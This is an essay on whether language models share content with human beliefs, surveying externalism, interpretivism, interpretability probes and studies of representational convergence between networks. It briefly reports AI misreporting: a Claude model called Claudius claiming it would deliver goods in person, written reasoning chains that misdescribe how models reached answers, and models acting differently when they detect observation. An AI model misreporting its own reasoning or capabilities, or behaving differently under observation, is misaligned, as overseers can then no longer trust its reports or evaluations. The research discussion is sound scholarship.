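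Chalmers responds by requiring structure inside each state. Each state of what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton has several components, and each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. For example, an automaton might have three components, each on or off. The first two never change, and the third is on at the next step if and only if the first two are both on. To implement this automaton, an object must have three regions that can vary independently and that would produce the right next state from any of the eight possible settings. An ordinary rock is very unlikely to have three such regions, and the brain's automaton would have vastly more components.

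A few odd cases still meet the conditions. In one, every region records the whole previous state, so a system with three components would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. No real object could do this, but Chalmers would still like to exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition. That requirement would come close to the distinction between natural and unnatural states that he had set aside. He also thinks the rule about separate regions may be too strict, since an ordinary computer can move a piece of data from one part of its memory to another.

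Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what a system would have done. He defends the weaker claim that, over a limited period, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. This is a serious challenge if the question is about consciousness, because it would be strange if disconnecting an unused part changed what someone was feeling. It is less serious for belief, since a sleeping cook believes that water boils at 100 °C largely because of what she would say and do if she woke up.

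Chalmers's conditions answer Putnam's argument about rocks, but they determine only which automata a system implements, not what its states are about. A system can also implement several automata at once. One pattern of transitions can fit two interpretations, as with the relays that could mean "and" or "or". A functional-role theory must therefore include a reason for preferring one interpretation, even when we know exactly how the system works.

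### Mild and radical indeterminacy

Lewis expected some mild indeterminacy to remain whatever constraints we place on interpretation, but not radical indeterminacy. Indeterminacy is mild if the rival interpretations agree about most of what matters to us, as with rabbits and rabbit stages. The cook and the robot agree about boiling water whether "water" applies to lasting bodies of water or to their brief stages, as long as we interpret both the same way. Most of our judgements that people share a belief would still be correct under mild indeterminacy.

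Under radical indeterminacy, by contrast, the robot might believe that the water was boiling and want to cook an egg on one perfectly good interpretation, but want to hide some cherries and have beliefs about them on another. It would then share the cook's belief on the first interpretation and not on the second, and no fact about the robot would make either interpretation correct. Nearly every judgement that two thinkers share a content would be indeterminate in the same way.

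Lewis said that if someone proved that two such interpretations both satisfied his six principles, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles. This makes his view difficult to refute, and Quine could object that it assumes there is a right answer for the missing principle to pick out, which Quine denied. But we are surely more confident that a man lowering an egg into boiling water wants to cook it than that any philosopher's list of principles is complete. Lewis also thought that nobody had produced a convincing example of radical indeterminacy. The best-known candidates, such as Putnam's cats and cherries and the thinking rock, depend on leaving out causes, naturalness or the way a system's parts affect one another. An interpreter who considers all of these might still be unable to decide whether the woman who calls emeralds blue is wrong about the stones or about the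 word, but she would have no reason to think the woman was talking about cherries.

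## What each position says about language models

An interpreter who watches a man lower an egg into a pan can infer what he wants as well as what he thinks. A language model that prints "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" performs no comparable action, so the interpreter has less behaviour to interpret. But engineers can read every number inside the model, while nobody can inspect a person's brain in that much detail.

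At least three things could have content: the sentence the model prints, the activations that led to it, and the model as a whole, considered as a believer. Someone can accept that one of these has content and deny that the others do. A photocopy of a chemistry textbook may contain the same sentence with its usual meaning, but nobody thinks the photocopier has a belief. The mercury in a thermometer carries information about the water's temperature without believing anything. So the model's sentence could mean exactly what the cook's does even if the model doesn't share her belief.

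The model in the running example has only received text. Many current assistants can also examine photographs, search the web and call other programs, as Shevlin (2026) points out in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. A model that can see a thermometer in a photograph has a connection with boiling water that the text-only model lacks, so a doubt about the text-only model may not apply to it.

### The printed sentence

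Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn what words mean from their form alone. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen brought externalism into this debate, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. If a model belongs to the community whose use of "Shakespeare" goes back to the poet, its "Shakespeare" could refer to him just as ours does, and by the same reasoning its "water" could refer to H2O.

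It isn't obvious what a model has to do to belong to a linguistic community. Kripke required each speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did, and whether models have intentions is part of the dispute. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, looks for theories of word meaning without this requirement. One comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers can recognise the thing named and add information about it. Consumers rely on the information that producers supply, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod thinks that models are only ever consumers. If we extend this to "water", cooks and chemists are among the producers, and the model relies on them when it uses the word.

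Evans thought that a speaker must show an intention to take part in a particular practice, so Grindrod has to modify Evans's view. When one sound belongs to several practices, as "bank" does, the intention determines which one the speaker is taking part in. Grindrod suggests that what comes later in the conversation might determine this instead.

Grindrod also uses Millikan's theory, on which people keep reproducing a word because it serves a function for speakers and hearers. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand hasn't used the sentence, because the functions of its words play no part in explaining the marks. Grindrod argues that the function of "water" does help explain why a model outputs the word, since training made the model sensitive to the factors that led people to write it.

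Lederman and Mahowald reach a similar conclusion about ordinary output without assuming that models have beliefs or intentions. They partly defend a view they call bibliotechnism, on which a model only passes on what people have written, as a library does. The difficulty is explaining how a sentence that nobody has written could inherit a meaning. They imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with random names from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. "Plato" gets its meaning from earlier uses, and the sentence keeps the structure of the original.

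A program that picked words at random might also print a sentence by luck, but nothing would connect the words to each other. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to wind blowing sand into the shape of a sentence. They think language models are more like the program that replaces names, because the models reliably produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would have produced gibberish if trained on gibberish.

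On all these accounts, the model's sentence has the same content as the cook's. The content also depends on the environment, as it does with the two robots. A model that learned from identical text on Twin Earth could have the same weights, but its sentence would be about XYZ.

An AI system's output isn't always in a public language. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a neural network called SmartCredit that gives a loan applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her the network's roughly 150,000 weighted connections, which she finds unhelpful. It can also tell her that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its outputs came close to the scores human assessors had given. With different training data, the same initial network might have become a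 program for judging political affiliation.

Cappelen and Dever argue that the content of AI systems needs an externalist explanation, but that existing externalist theories assume too much about humans. They propose generalising these theories by asking which assignment of content would give an interpreter the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald object with an imaginary frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain". People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it isn't a use of the word. This is a good objection to relying so heavily on what listeners can learn, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that SmartCredit's history helps to determine what 550 means.

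### A name the model made up

Some output can't easily get its meaning from earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but we can suppose that nobody in the training text had used it for him. In a second example, which they consider stronger, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts, and uses the names to describe it. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist until the model drew them.

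A bibliotechnist could say that these names get their reference from human intentions at some other stage. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- People who rated the model's answers during training might supply the intentions. But models without this training also produce apparently meaningful text, and could probably invent names too.
- The designers might have intended all the model's words to be meaningful, as a thermometer's maker intends every reading to stand for a temperature. But two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced names that referred.
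- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random process could produce the same prompt by chance, with no user behind it.
- Readers might give the name its meaning by how they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising reply, but it has trouble excluding the frog.

They argue that the simplest explanation is that the model intended to name somebody, so the examples are some evidence that models have intentions. They grant that one could instead deny that the invented names refer.

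A new name may also get its reference from the ordinary words that introduce it. "Marion Starlight" comes with a description, and if the words in it have their usual meanings, they pick out Robespierre without any help from the name. Similarly, "The roof is called Zed" might attach "Zed" to part of a picture because of what the sentence means. Kripke would say that introducing a name takes an intention, but he was describing how people do it. "Water" is an old word, so the argument doesn't affect the model's sentence about boiling. It matters here only as evidence that the model might be a believer.

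### What training could give an inner state

Grindrod thinks it is harder to find content in a model's inner states than in its words. He discusses a 2023 proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who set two conditions for a state to represent something. A causal link must carry information about the thing, and the system's history must have given it a function that involves the world. They think models meet the first condition, because text can connect a model with Birmingham much as it connects us with Aristotle.

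The second condition is harder to meet, because a model trained only to predict missing words seems to have a function that involves only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière thought that later training could add a function involving the world. For instance, people might rate a model's answers for truth, and engineers might then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones rated true.

Grindrod replies that this later training was relatively marginal. GPT-3 was already impressive before anyone fine-tuned it, so it would be odd if fine-tuning were what gave it content. But a selection process can give something a function even if it barely improves overall performance. The claim that later training is marginal is also out of date. Chalmers notes that developers now use reinforcement learning on models' chains of reasoning, and that this has made models much better at mathematics and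 other reasoning tasks.

Grindrod makes a better argument using an elaborate artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model could learn to predict and write text in this language, so successful prediction can't be enough to give a model content about the world.

This doesn't show that a model trained on English lacks such content. "100" often follows "water boils at" in English partly because water boils at 100 °C and people who measured it wrote the result down. If content comes from whatever relation to the world explains a system's success, as Shea holds, this connection might be enough, even though the model would have learned "90" just as readily if the books had said so. The same is true of a pupil who knows the boiling point only from books, and her belief is still about water.

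### Inferences and structure

Functional-role semantics makes the model's contact with water less important. In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill proposed that meanings consist in relations among concepts, so that a model could have meanings without perceiving anything. There was already evidence that a network could learn such relations from raw text. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "man" to "woman" in a network's space of word vectors had roughly the same length and direction as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody had labelled any of the words as masculine or feminine.

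On this view, to share the cook's belief, a model would have to make the inferences that matter. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues located the part of the model GPT-J that was most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then changed it so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But other researchers found such edits fragile. When the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the edited model didn't answer "The Eiffel Tower", although anyone who believed the tower was in Rome could infer this. This failure may reveal more about the editing method than about the model's ordinary states. These experiments show how to test for a functional role, but someone still has to decide which inferences matter.

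The relations inside a model can also match the structure of something it has never perceived. In another experiment Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a probe, a small program that learns to detect a feature from a network's activations, to tell which squares held black or white pieces. When the researchers altered the activations for a square from black to white, the network's moves suited the altered board, so the probe had found something that guided play.

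Structure alone doesn't determine content, though. Suppose a model's states for ether, alcohol and water are arranged in order of the liquids' boiling points. The same order could represent the heights of three people. More structure excludes many such alternatives. But a model trained on Grindrod's meaningless language could also have a lot of structure, and its states would be about nothing. A structural theorist can connect the arrangement with liquids by appealing to the people who wrote about liquids in the training text, but that makes the account partly externalist.

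### When an inner state is a belief

A state can represent something without being a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise four conditions for belief that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024:

- **Accuracy.** The states should be true in cases where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** They should fit together. For example, a system that treats "water boils at 100 °C" as true should treat its negation as false.
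- **Uniformity.** The same kind of state should occur in different domains, such as geography and cooking.
- **Use.** The states should help to produce what the system does.

Researchers have looked for representations of truth in language models with probes that try to distinguish true sentences from false ones. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported success, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the method failed on negated sentences, so the probe had not found a general representation of truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found that, in sufficiently large models, true and false statements separated along a direction in the space of activations. The result carried over to other sets of statements, and Marks and Tegmark could make a model treat a false statement as true by changing its activations.

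Bürger and colleagues then argued that there are two such directions, one that separates true from false statements generally and another that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative. The later results are good evidence for accuracy and uniformity. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have inner representations according to several theories of representation, but they find the evidence about use unclear. Friedman and Duede report that there is no consensus on whether models have beliefs.

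The four conditions help to determine whether a model believes something, but they don't explain why its belief is about water.

### The model as a believer

Interpretivists attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour, without needing to find an inner state for each belief. On Lederman and Mahowald's version, a system has beliefs if the hypothesis that it does explains its behaviour well enough. This depends on how accurate the hypothesis's predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances they cover, and how easy they are to derive. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then says that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. One could in principle explain each word by the model's weights, but it is far easier to predict these answers by supposing that the model believes what the user told it.

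Interpretivists can attribute beliefs to a language model that makes some mistakes. If the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it helps predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if the model contradicted itself about everything, attributing beliefs to it would not help predict what it says, and interpretivists would deny that it had any.

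A more serious rival interpretation is that the model's beliefs are about words. Chalmers raises this possibility because a model's main actions are utterances and it was initially trained to predict words. Perhaps the model believes only that "100" is the most likely continuation of "water boils at", and aims to print likely continuations. This interpretation predicts the same answer, and also that the model will readily continue a story in which water boils at 50 °C.

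To use the rival hypothesis that a language model only produces likely words, an interpreter would have to work out which words were likely. Often the easiest way to do this is to ask what a well-informed person would say about water, which uses the ordinary interpretation again. The rival hypothesis is more plausible for a model that merely continues whatever text it receives than for an assistant that corrects a user who gets water's boiling point wrong.

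The beliefs may instead belong to a character that the model plays, as Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023. Shevlin objects that we can usually predict a character's behaviour because the actor or author has real beliefs and intentions. If the model has none, something else must explain why our predictions succeed. One could cite the people who wrote the training text, but Shevlin thinks this explains too little about assistants that take in new information and cooperate with other agents while keeping a stable persona.

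This doesn't make everything a model says about itself credible. Shevlin describes how Anthropic had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending-machine business in its offices. Claudius said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An interpreter has little reason to attribute that plan to Claudius, because it had no way to carry it out.

Shevlin proposes treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other states. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they often don't work out what would follow from this, so their state resembles ordinary belief in some ways but not others. A model's belief about Lu might last only one conversation, while its belief about boiling water would come from training and last much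 longer. Shevlin deliberately leaves open whether models' states have genuine content. On his proposal, the cook and the model could share a content even if the model's attitude to it is only partly like belief.

To find out whether the model's belief is about H2O or XYZ, an interpreter would also have to ask where its text came from.

### Reading thoughts from the inside

Chalmers proposes a research programme, propositional interpretability, that would use facts about a system's computation to work out its beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes. Its long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of the attitudes that matter most. A simple log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers sees this as a version of Lewis's problem about Karl, except that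 researchers can have almost complete information about an AI system's computation.

Chalmers relies on two kinds of principle to get from computation to content. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, while according to use principles, it represents what it directs later processing and behaviour towards. Probes mainly apply information principles, and editing experiments apply use principles.

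No existing method comes close to producing a full thought log. In 2024, Anthropic researchers studied Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-encodes the model's activations using a very large number of units. Their largest version had 34 million units, with only about a hundred active at a time. One unit responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. But a list of active concepts doesn't show what the model believes, since "water", "boil" and "100 °C" could all be active whether the model judged that water boils at 100 °C or that it doesn't.

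Jiahai Feng and colleagues have made some progress on this with probes that detect which concepts a model has bound together. For example, when a model reads a short text about Greg, the probes can recover from its activations that Greg lives in Italy. Models' written chains of reasoning already consist of sentences, but they are often inaccurate about how the model reached its answer.

Externalism also poses a difficulty, because inspecting a model's computation could not distinguish a belief about H2O from one about XYZ. Chalmers suggests three responses. Researchers could include facts about the environment in what they interpret, although it may be hard to know which ones. They could restrict the log to narrow content, which Chalmers thinks all mental states have as well as broad content. Or, when they lack facts about the environment, they could use descriptions such as "the clear liquid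 around here" instead of "water".

Narrow content would probably be enough to predict what a model will do next, which is much of what Chalmers wants. It is less useful for finding out whether the model shares the cook's belief, for the same reason as with two people. The description also has to change for a text-only model, which has no obvious "here". "The liquid that people call 'water'" would fit better, but the log would then refer to the community that externalists say determines the content.

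Friedman and Duede also think that looking inside a model is insufficient, because existing probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and act accordingly, without believing it. What people accept varies with the practical stakes, whereas belief is supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. To tell which state a model is in, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how it behaves.

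Friedman and Duede also point out that a probe for truth might have detected something else, such as what experts widely believe. "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" is both true and widely believed by experts, so testing the probe on that sentence can't show which of the two it detects. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience: someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would never discover that birds fly. They want researchers to study a model's behaviour while varying the prompts, the earlier conversation, the available tools and the training.

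This is a good reason not to rely on probes alone, but Chalmers needn't disagree. He would construct a thought log from facts that include a system's inputs, outputs and history, and what it would do under other conditions. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural tests also have a weakness, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Internal evidence could then help explain the difference.

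### The verdicts side by side

| Position | Does the printed sentence have the same content as the cook's? | Does a state of the model have the same content as her belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism about public language | Yes, if the model takes part in our use of "water" | This doesn't follow from the verdict on the sentence |
| Teleosemantics | Yes, on Grindrod's application of Millikan | Doubtful after word prediction alone, more plausible after training that rewards true answers |
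| Functional-role semantics | Yes, if the state behind it has the right role | Yes, if the model makes the inferences that matter |
| Structure alone | Undetermined | Undetermined, because the same structure fits other subject matter |
| Interpretivism | Yes, if the best interpretation of the model's words matches ours | Yes, if the best interpretation includes the belief and connects "water" with H2O |

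On the first two positions, the printed sentence can mean the same as the cook's. Bibliotechnists accept this too, but deny that the model believes anything. Under both teleosemantics and interpretivism, the case is stronger for an assistant whose training rewards true answers than for a model that only continues text. For teleosemantics, this is because the training gives the assistant's states a new history, and for interpretivism, because it makes the assistant's behaviour easier to explain by beliefs about the world.

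## Whether separately trained networks come to represent the same things

Language models from different companies all give 100 °C as the boiling point of water at sea level. To find out whether they share more than the answer, researchers can give two networks the same inputs and compare what happens inside them, as Laakso and Cottrell did in 1998 with small networks that sorted colours. Researchers now compare models with billions of weights this way, and some think the results point to a common representation of the world.

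### Shadows of one scene

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are becoming more alike. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly place the same items close together. Huh and colleagues suggest that the networks are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a kettle and the caption "a kettle on a stove" are like two shadows of one scene, and a network that learned enough from either photographs or captions might recover the same facts about such scenes.

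Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, explain the idealised argument behind this. Suppose that kettles appear in 10% of scenes, steam appears in 10%, and both appear in 5%. If kettles and steam were unrelated, both would appear in only 1%, so they occur together five times as often as we would expect by chance. The logarithm of this ratio is the pair's pointwise mutual information:

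- PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

Some methods train a network to arrange its vectors so that multiplying two of them gives roughly this number. Suppose every event produces exactly one image and one piece of text, and no two events produce the same image or the same text. The table of these numbers is then the same for images as for text. With unlimited data, an image network and a text network trained this way would end up with the same arrangement, apart from a rotation.

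Ordinary captions don't meet this condition, since "a kettle on a stove" fits countless photographs. Ramidi and Scharp add that plenty of writing doesn't record observations at all. Huh and colleagues also offer less idealised reasons to expect convergence. Fewer arrangements suit a network that has to do many tasks than one that does only a few, larger networks are more likely to find such an arrangement, and training favours simple ones. Still, only measurement can establish whether networks converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus about the "Platonic object" they would be converging on.

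### Four inputs in two spaces

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of measure. *Kernel alignment* compares all the similarities among the inputs at once. For each network, researchers make a table, or kernel, of how similar its vectors for every two inputs are, after subtracting the average vector. If K*ᵢⱼ* and L*ᵢⱼ* are the entries for inputs *i* and *j* in the two tables, the usual score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is:

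- CKA = Σ K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ* / √(Σ K*ᵢⱼ*² × Σ L*ᵢⱼ*²)

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. Like Laakso and Cottrell's correlation, it doesn't change if we rotate or enlarge a space.

The other measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, uses only which inputs are closest to each other. For each input, researchers list its *k* nearest neighbours in each network and count how many are on both lists. The score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common.

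The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two networks represent a kettle, a teapot, a dog and a wolf at these distances:

| Pair | Distance in network 1 | Distance in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle and teapot | 1 | 9.9 |
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 9.9 |
| Every other pair | 10 | 10 |

In both networks, the kettle's nearest neighbour is the teapot and the dog's is the wolf, so for *k* = 1 the neighbour score is a perfect 1. But the four things form two tight clusters in network 1 and are spread almost evenly in network 2.

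The CKA score is about 0.60, but we would get almost the same score without matching the inputs correctly. Suppose we shuffle the labels in network 2, so that we compare its state for the dog with the other network's state for the kettle, for example. Averaged over every possible shuffle, CKA is still about 0.58, whereas the average neighbour score falls to one third.

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports the same problem in large networks. The CKA score expected by chance rises roughly in proportion to the number of entries in each vector divided by the number of inputs tested. In the comparison of vision and language models, this ratio was as high as 8. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so they could seem to become more alike even if they had nothing in common.

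The chance level for neighbours doesn't depend on the length of the vectors. Each of *n* inputs has *n* − 1 possible neighbours. If one network's list contains *k* of them and the other's contains *k* chosen at random, each neighbour on the second list has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being on the first. For 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

Network depth also inflates similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 such pairs. The best of 768 scores will be higher than the best of 50, even between unrelated networks.

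Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which caption goes with which picture. They repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, many times on shuffled data. They choose a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A score at or below the threshold counts as zero, and they rescale higher scores so that perfect agreement is still 1. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

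They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same kind of test as Huh and colleagues, with 1,024 images and their captions. Correction lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and other measures of overall shape also lost most of their trend. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no agreement after correction, so the networks matched in which inputs are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are.

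Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks come to represent the same items as near each other. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, because items would also have the same neighbours in networks with the same overall geometry.

Even the agreement about neighbours is modest. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) measured it for 15 pairs of vision and language models, counting ten neighbours for each image. With 256 images, the typical pair shared about 9% of neighbours, compared with 4% by chance. With 16,384 images, it shared only 0.85%, which is about fourteen times the chance level but only about one shared neighbour for every twelve images. The ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together, so the networks have to agree on finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours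 grew in proportion to the collection, the score was fairly stable. Two networks may agree that a picture of a kettle is more like one of a teapot than one of a dog, but disagree about which of a hundred kettles it most resembles.

### From strict to lenient

Shi and colleagues think that researchers disagree about convergence partly because they require different things of two networks. The main requirements, from strictest to most lenient, are that the networks agree on:

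- all the distances between inputs
- the order of all these distances, from shortest to longest
- for each input, the order of the other inputs by their distance from it
- for each input, its *k* nearest neighbours.

Networks that meet one requirement also meet those below it. The Platonic hypothesis, in its ideal form, implies that networks meet the strictest requirement, while the Aristotelian hypothesis is only that they meet the most lenient. Ignoring ties, the two networks in the kettle example fail the strictest requirement but meet all the others. Stretching the distances while preserving their order can lower CKA without changing any neighbours.

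Real networks differ by more than such a stretch. Shi and colleagues compared 136 pairs of vision and language models and looked for an order-preserving change that would turn one network's distances into the other's. Such a change typically explained at most about 0.1% of the mismatch beyond what shifting and scaling explained. So vision and language models differ in which things they represent as more alike.

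Another proposal is to compare the networks' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. This requirement is neither stronger nor weaker than sharing all neighbour lists, because networks can meet either one without meeting the other. In practice, it added little, because about 88% of the links that the networks shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

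Shi and colleagues also dispute part of the case against the Platonic hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues correct the best score over all pairs of layers, but the threshold for that score depends mostly on the layers where CKA is highest by chance, which may not be the layers that agree best. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, where 1 would mean that the score always rises with size. In the Pythia family, it changed the trend only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This seems right, although some of the trends are based on only three model sizes.

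How the data are prepared can matter as much. Huh and colleagues clip the networks' features before scaling each vector to the same length. Shi and colleagues found that without clipping, the trends with model size in one family of networks reversed at a middle layer, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbours. So agreement about neighbours remains after correction for chance, but even its growth with model size can depend on whether the features are clipped.

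### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that trained language models were less alike than untrained ones, whose weights were still random. If networks become alike by learning about the same world, the trained models should have been more alike. The researchers gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each problem. The average CKA score was 0.612 for pairs of trained models and 0.864 for pairs of untrained models. Neighbour scores were also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592).

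Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture and that training makes them less similar. Correcting for chance would not remove all of this similarity, because shuffling the problems would lower the untrained models' neighbour scores far below 0.592. The untrained models process the same text in similar ways. Problems from one source are also likely to have a similar format, which could make even an untrained network group them together.

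The comparison has weaknesses. The CKA scores are uncorrected, although 800 problems are few for vectors of this size. Usama and Chang also don't state which layers the 0.612 comes from, which could change the result. Elsewhere in the paper, trained models score 0.944 in their middle layers, above the untrained models' 0.864, but only 0.274 in the layers after a model has begun to settle on an answer. An average over all layers could hide that training makes models more alike in some of them.

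The result also has little bearing on comparisons between vision and language models. Two untrained language models given the same sentence share an input, but an untrained vision model given a photograph has nothing in common with an untrained language model given the caption, so it would be hard to explain agreement between them by architecture. The baseline is a serious problem for anyone who takes a high score between two language models as proof that they have learned the same facts.

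Usama and Chang also found that models' states were more alike on problems that most of the models failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. The states were more alike when the models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). So two models can have very similar states even when one is about to answer 100 °C and the other 90 °C. If content depends on what a state leads a system to say and infer, a high similarity score is poor evidence of shared content.

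### Comparing models with brains

Human brains provide a harder test than other language models, because they have a different architecture and learn differently. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions from the Platonic hypothesis. If models approach an ideal representation as they improve, and brains share that representation, brain activity should match larger models better than smaller ones, models trained on a broad set of tasks better than models trained on a narrow one, and models that handle both images and text better than models that handle only one.

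Ramidi and Scharp survey other comparisons with brains. In one, researchers recorded the electrical activity of people's brains as they listened to stories. They then compared the similarities between words in the recordings with the similarities between the same words in two language models. The correlation was about 0.086 for a model that takes a word's context into account and 0.057 for one that doesn't. Both are very weak, although noise in scalp recordings would hide some of any resemblance.

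Another study compared GPT-2, an early language model, with activity in a part of the brain involved in language. Researchers fitted a simple mapping from the model's vectors to the brain activity using about 90% of the words, and the mapping could then predict the activity for the remaining words. This is better evidence of a common arrangement, because a mapping that only memorised pairs would fail on new words. But the model learned from text that people wrote, which could be why it and the person share an arrangement.

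A comparison between species avoids this difficulty. Researchers showed the same 92 pictures to humans and macaques and found that human brain activity resembled activity in a macaque's visual cortex within about a tenth of a second. Macaques don't read or write, so the resemblance can't come from language, but it could come from shared ancestry. Similar responses to pictures also don't show that two minds can share a belief about something like boiling water.

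### Translating without a dictionary

All the scores so far require a researcher to pair the inputs, for instance a photograph with its caption. Laakso and Cottrell's measure had the same weakness. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no such pairs in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They worked with text encoders, networks that turn a passage of text into a vector, or embedding. Different encoders produce very different vectors for the same passage, so the vectors can't be compared directly.

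Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors from one encoder's space into another's through a shared intermediate space. Like other methods in its family, it requires that the translated vectors be hard to tell apart, as a group, from real vectors in the target space, and that translating a vector there and back return roughly the original. Neither requirement depends on knowing which vectors come from the same text.

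Jha and colleagues then checked the translations against the right answers, using 65,536 texts in batches of 8,192. In one translation, the nearest real vector was the correct one 99% of the time. When the vectors were left unchanged, the correct one ranked about 4,169th on average, no better than chance. Another method produced vectors fairly close to the right ones, with a similarity of 0.70 compared with vec2vec's 0.80, but the nearest real vector was almost never the correct one. Being similar to the correct vector isn't enough to identify it, because many wrong candidates may be just as similar.

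We can recover the pairing when an arrangement is irregular enough. In the kettle example, 8 of the 24 ways of pairing the four inputs fit the distances equally well, since we can swap the dog with the wolf or the two animals with the two kitchen objects. Larger collections have fewer such symmetries. Ramidi and Scharp report work in which matching concepts without pairs became easier as their number grew.

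They also describe an attempt by Schnaus and colleagues to match vision and language models in this way. Ten categories of object can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, and by checking all of them the researchers matched up to 100% of the categories correctly. In a harder test, their system classified 51.1% of pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Images and text evidently share some structure, though much less than two text encoders do.

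### Aligned, but about what?

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) give the most direct argument against drawing conclusions about content from these results. They accept that "representation" is a useful engineering term for a network's internal encoding, but argue that similarity between two networks' encodings doesn't show what the encodings are about. In particular, alignment doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because two networks can be perfectly aligned whether their states mean "dog" or "dog or horse at dusk".

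The results on chance similarity seem quite different from this problem, although Landau and Keren think they give it a practical form. Gröger and colleagues found that unrelated networks can score highly by chance, and shuffling the data corrects for that. But horses at dusk are linked to the "dog" state because they look like dogs, not by chance, so neither shuffling nor more data would remove the link.

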